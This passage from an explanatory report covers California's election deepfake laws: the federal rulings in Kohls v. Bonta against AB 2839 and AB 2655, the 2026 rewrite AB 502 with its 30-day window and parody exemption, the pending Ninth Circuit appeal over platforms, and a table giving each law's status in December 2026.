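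A small notice at the end might do less damage, and California asked Mendez to remove the size requirement and keep the rest. He refused, because the remaining rule would single out humour for labelling while leaving more harmful fakes unlabelled. He also struck down the spoken notice requirement, which he had left in place in 2024. A rule requiring labels on deceptive election media in general would not single out humour, but it would still force people to speak and would have to pass strict scrutiny.

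### The ruling on platforms

X and Rumble won on other grounds. On 5 August 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, and gave his reasons aloud. He signed the written version, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), on 20 August.

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. Deciding whether to leave a user's video up or take it down is a publisher's decision. AB 2655 would have let candidates and officials sue a platform for not making that decision the way California required.

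Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment, because federal law settled the matter. Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert had argued that it did, since platforms would have had to remove their posts. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), they temporarily set that argument aside, and in return Bonta and Weber promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service. The promise ends if they appeal and a higher court overturns the judgment.

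### Whom the orders protect

| Date of order | Law | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 (preliminary) | AB 2839, except the spoken label | Everyone |
| 20 August 2025 (permanent) | AB 2655 | X Corp. and Rumble |
| 28 August 2025 (by agreement) | AB 2655 | All online services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube |
| 29 August 2025 (permanent) | AB 2839 | Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert |

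The final order on AB 2839 protects far fewer people than the preliminary one did. The plaintiffs had asked Mendez to block enforcement against everyone, but he protected only "the named Plaintiffs" and didn't explain why. The likely reason is *Trump v. CASA*, a June 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court sharply limited the power of federal judges to protect people who aren't parties to a case.

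All four orders bind Bonta, Weber and people acting for or with them. They do not mention the private citizens who could sue under AB 2839. No order stopped someone who saw Kohls's video from suing for damages, but that person would have had to persuade another judge that Mendez was wrong.

Musk's company has an injunction against AB 2655, but Musk himself is not a plaintiff in the AB 2839 case. The final order in that case gives him less protection than Kohls because it does not cover Musk's own posts.

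### What is left of Musk's claim

Musk was right that the law protects parody. Mendez treated the video as parody and held that California could neither punish Kohls for it nor make him use the required label. The ruling contradicted Newsom's flat statement that he had made the video illegal.

But calling a deepfake a parody does not by itself make it legal, and Mendez never held that it did. A video can still be defamatory if a reasonable viewer would take it as a factual claim about someone, and Mendez's argument against AB 2839 relied partly on people still being able to sue for defamation.

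The rulings deal much less with deepfakes that are meant to deceive. None of AB 2839's challengers wanted to publish one. Mendez acknowledged that the law had some constitutional uses, such as against defamation and fraud, and suggested that a narrower law might survive.

The hardest case is a realistic fake of a candidate taking a bribe, released the night before an election. It is not a lie about how to vote, and a defamation suit would come too late. Mendez's preferred remedy is more speech, and he quoted a passage from *Whitney v. California* (1927) that recommends it only "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. There usually is time during a 120-day ban like California's, but there may not be on the last night. Mendez did not have to decide whether a ban covering only the final days would be constitutional.

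## What did California change in 2026, and what is in force now?

Newsom signed AB 502 on 19 September 2026, two years after he signed AB 2839. Pellerin wrote both bills. AB 502 rewrites the section of the Elections Code that AB 2839 created. It is California's attempt at the narrower law that Mendez had suggested might survive. Like AB 2839, it is an urgency statute, so it took effect in time for the election of 3 November 2026.

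### From certified mail to deepfakes

According to CalMatters' successive summaries (2026), Pellerin introduced AB 502 in February 2025 as a bill about sending election notices by certified mail. The Assembly passed it in that form on 24 April by 75 votes to 0. In June, eight months after the first injunction and before Mendez's final ruling, she replaced its contents with a rewrite of AB 2839, her deepfake law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) quotes her as wanting to change that law "in several small but important ways to better withstand constitutional challenge".

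The June 2025 version kept the 120-day window and the test of harm to a candidate. Senators shelved the bill that September, ten days after Mendez struck down AB 2839. When they took it up again in June 2026, they cut the window to 30 days, replaced the harm test and added the urgency clause. The Senate passed it 30 to 9 on 25 August 2026, and the Assembly agreed 61 to 17 five days later, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026).

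The full Assembly therefore voted on the deepfake rules only once, and the earlier 75–0 vote is no evidence of support for them.

### The 30-day window

AB 502 covers fakes of candidates and elected officials only in the 30 days before an election. For fakes of elections officials and voting equipment, it also covers the 38 days after the election, down from 60. The full text is in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026).

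Mendez had not suggested a shorter window, but it responds to his preference for more speech over censorship. More speech needs time to work, and the legislature now argues that voters start to concentrate on elections in the final weeks, when disinformation "may not be corrected before voters cast their votes". This is a better reason for a ban than the slogan about a "first-ever" AI election, which remains in the findings but is now in the past tense.

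For the 3 November 2026 election, the window for candidates opened on 4 October, 15 days after Newsom signed the bill. The window for elections officials and equipment runs to 11 December.

The law Newsom signed in 2026 would not have covered the Harris video post that he said "should be illegal", whatever viewers believed, because the post fell outside the new window. Kohls and Musk posted the video 102 days before the 2024 election. Musk reshared it on 17 September 2024, 49 days before the election, which was also too early to be covered.

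### From harming a candidate to mattering to voters

AB 2839 banned fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate. AB 502 bans fakes of a candidate that would be "material to a voter's electoral decisions" or to public confidence in how an election is run or in its outcome.

This change responds to Mendez's finding that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, and it removes that bias by banning more speech. For example, AB 2839 allowed a realistic fake video of a candidate pulling a child out of a burning house because it flatters the candidate, but AB 502 treats it like a fake of the same candidate taking a bribe.

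The new test fits the legislature's preferred example, a robocall that imitates the governor's voice and tells people their voting site has changed, better than the old test did. Under AB 502, such a call should meet the test if it affects people's decisions about voting.

The change does less to reduce vagueness. Mendez had objected that the effect of a fake on a candidate's prospects depends on who is watching. The same is true of whether a fake matters to voters, and AB 502 does not define "material". Judges could draw on fraud law, which has long used the word for facts important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision, but a creator still has to predict how voters will react.

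AB 502 also does not require anyone to prove actual harm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had suggested limiting the law to false speech that actually interferes with voting, or to lies about when, where and how to vote, but the legislature adopted neither limit.

### Parody without a label

AB 502 exempts a fake, even an unlabeled one, if a reasonable person would understand that it is satire or parody. Creators who are unsure can still protect themselves with the parody label, and they may now use "substantially similar language" instead of the state's exact words. Pellerin had defended the old rule in Fortune (2024) as a simple request to "just mark that video as digitally altered for parody purposes."

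California read AB 2839 as already excluding obvious parody, and on that reading the new exemption adds almost nothing. Mendez read the law more broadly, so that it might cover a convincing clone of Harris's voice saying ridiculous things. The new exemption would protect such a clone if a reasonable person would understand that it was a joke. The exemption would help Kohls if Farid was right about how most people would take the video, but not if Weissman was.

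The California Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that this was enough, because the bill "still places conditions on speech that could qualify as parody or satire". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition jointly opposed the bill, arguing that parody is protected whether or not anyone gets the joke. That goes a little too far, since defamation law also depends on what a reasonable person would understand. Their stronger objection was that AB 502 can apply to people who repost a fake they had no part in making. The committee listed no supporters for the bill.

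AB 502 also shrinks the label. In a video, the letters must be at least 4% of the picture's height or width, whichever is less. That is about 43 pixels in an ordinary high-definition video, so the label would take up a line or two, whereas the old one would have filled Kohls's whole frame. Images posted online need 11-point type, and flyers need 14-point.

Videos must still show a label throughout. Audio must still include a spoken notice at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in longer recordings, although Mendez struck down that rule in 2025. He also said a smaller label would not fix the problem, because the state would still be singling out humour. California's best answer is that recognisable parody no longer needs a label.

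### Who can sue

Mendez had called the range of people who could sue under AB 2839 "almost boundless", because it included anyone who saw a fake. AB 502 takes that right away from viewers and gives it to the person depicted.

The bill's official summary stops there, but the operative text gives the right to sue to "a depicted individual, candidate or committee participating in the election, or elections official". The natural reading is that candidates, committees and elections officials can still sue even if they are not depicted, because the bill defines "depicted individual" separately and AB 2839 already allowed the other three to sue. One could argue, though, that "depicted" applies to the whole list.

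Mendez had suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates whom false speech had harmed, but under AB 502 a campaign committee could apparently sue a comedian over a fake of somebody else. Committees have lawyers, money and a reason to sue shortly before an election, so they may be more of a threat to the comedian than an offended viewer was.

AB 502 also still treats speakers differently. A candidate can post a labelled fake of herself, and news organisations can show fakes if they make clear that the material is not authentic. A teacher who makes a serious deepfake to show how the technology works has no such exemption, though a clear label would help her argue that nobody could mistake it for real.

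### How Newsom presented it

In 2024 Newsom boasted on X about making one particular video illegal. In 2026 he signed AB 502 as part of a package against interference by President Donald Trump. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026) leads with new felonies for seizing ballots and election records. Its one-sentence entry for AB 502 in the list of bills says that the bill "makes modifications" to the law on deceptive election content, but does not mention parody or that a federal judge had struck down the previous version.

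AB 686, a bill by Berman in the same package, moves the expiry date of the 2019 deepfake law from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031. The Assembly gave it final approval on 30 August 2026 by 63 votes to 14, a similar margin to AB 502's that day, according to LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026).

The 2019 law has several features that Mendez found missing from AB 2839. For instance, only the candidate shown can sue, and satire is exempt without conditions. The law also covers the 60 days before an election, twice as long as the new window. From 60 to 31 days before an election, it is the only one of these laws that lets a candidate sue the maker of a deepfake.

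### The appeal over platforms

California is still trying to revive AB 2655, the law that would make large platforms remove or label election deepfakes. The state has never enforced it. Bonta and Weber agreed to successive pauses in enforcement while the case was before Mendez, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* docket in Pollard (2025). On 19 September 2025 they appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states (No. 25-6138).

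The dispute is mainly about whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers, which Section 230 forbids. California argues that it does not, because platforms "have no editorial discretion about whether to remove or label material" that meets the law's definition (state's brief, quoted in X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*, 2026). The state also argues that AB 2655 does not require platforms to monitor posts, and that a platform would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for its choices as a publisher.

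X replies that Section 230 prevents California from taking away a platform's choice about what to publish. It cites a 2025 case in which the Ninth Circuit applied the immunity because Twitter could have avoided liability only by removing users' posts. X adds that every statute creates a duty to obey it, so on California's theory a state could get around Section 230 just by passing a law. X also argues that platforms would have many decisions to make. The state's own lawyer would not tell Mendez whether the Harris video was materially deceptive, and a platform would have to decide that within 72 hours.

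X has the stronger argument, at least under the precedents it cites. Under California's reading, the more completely a state dictated what platforms must take down, the less protection they would have.

Rumble, the Babylon Bee, Rickert and Kohls make the same argument about Section 230 and add that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review videos by hand. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), those staff would need to know what at least 866 candidates had really said in the 2026 elections. The brief also notes that AB 2655 originally contained a clause preserving platforms' rights under Section 230, but legislators deleted it within weeks.

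Platforms can label deepfakes without such a law. YouTube marks Kohls's video as "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

California filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and the challengers responded on 11 March. Outside groups have filed eleven briefs supporting the challengers, according to X's law firm (Cahill, 2026). The court does not appear to have heard argument or ruled by early December 2026. If it sides with California, a court will still have to decide the First Amendment question that Mendez put aside.

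### What nobody has tested yet

California seems to have accepted defeat over AB 2839. It did not appeal the 2024 injunction, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only AB 2655, and the time for a separate appeal has long passed. The state probably preferred rewriting the law to defending a version that its own author wanted to change.

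No one is known to have challenged AB 502 or sued under it, although a case in a local court could easily go unnoticed. It is unclear how much the 2025 injunction still protects Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. Mendez barred the state from enforcing AB 2839 against them, but AB 502 has replaced the text he ruled on.

A ruling from Montana suggests that AB 502 would be hard to defend in court. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 US District Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new election deepfake law. Her decision does not bind judges in California, but it involved a group already accused of a violation, whereas Kohls sued before anyone had tried to use AB 2839 against him.

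None of the four lawsuits before Mendez challenged AB 2355, which requires campaign committees to disclose their use of AI. AB 502 lets candidates use the AB 2355 notice on deepfakes of themselves. It is unclear whether the Fair Political Practices Commission has penalised anyone under AB 2355.

| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **AB 730** (2019 deepfake law) | In force; AB 686 extends it to 1 January 2031 |
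| **AB 2839** (original text) | Replaced by AB 502 on 19 September 2026, after Mendez had ruled it unconstitutional |
| **AB 502** (rewritten AB 2839) | In force; the window for candidates closed on 3 November, and the one for elections officials and equipment runs to 11 December; no known challenge |
| **AB 2655** (platforms) | Not enforced; an injunction protects X and Rumble, and the state has promised not to enforce it against other online services; appeal apparently pending |
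| **AB 2355** (campaign committees) | In force since 1 January 2025; not part of the lawsuits before Mendez |
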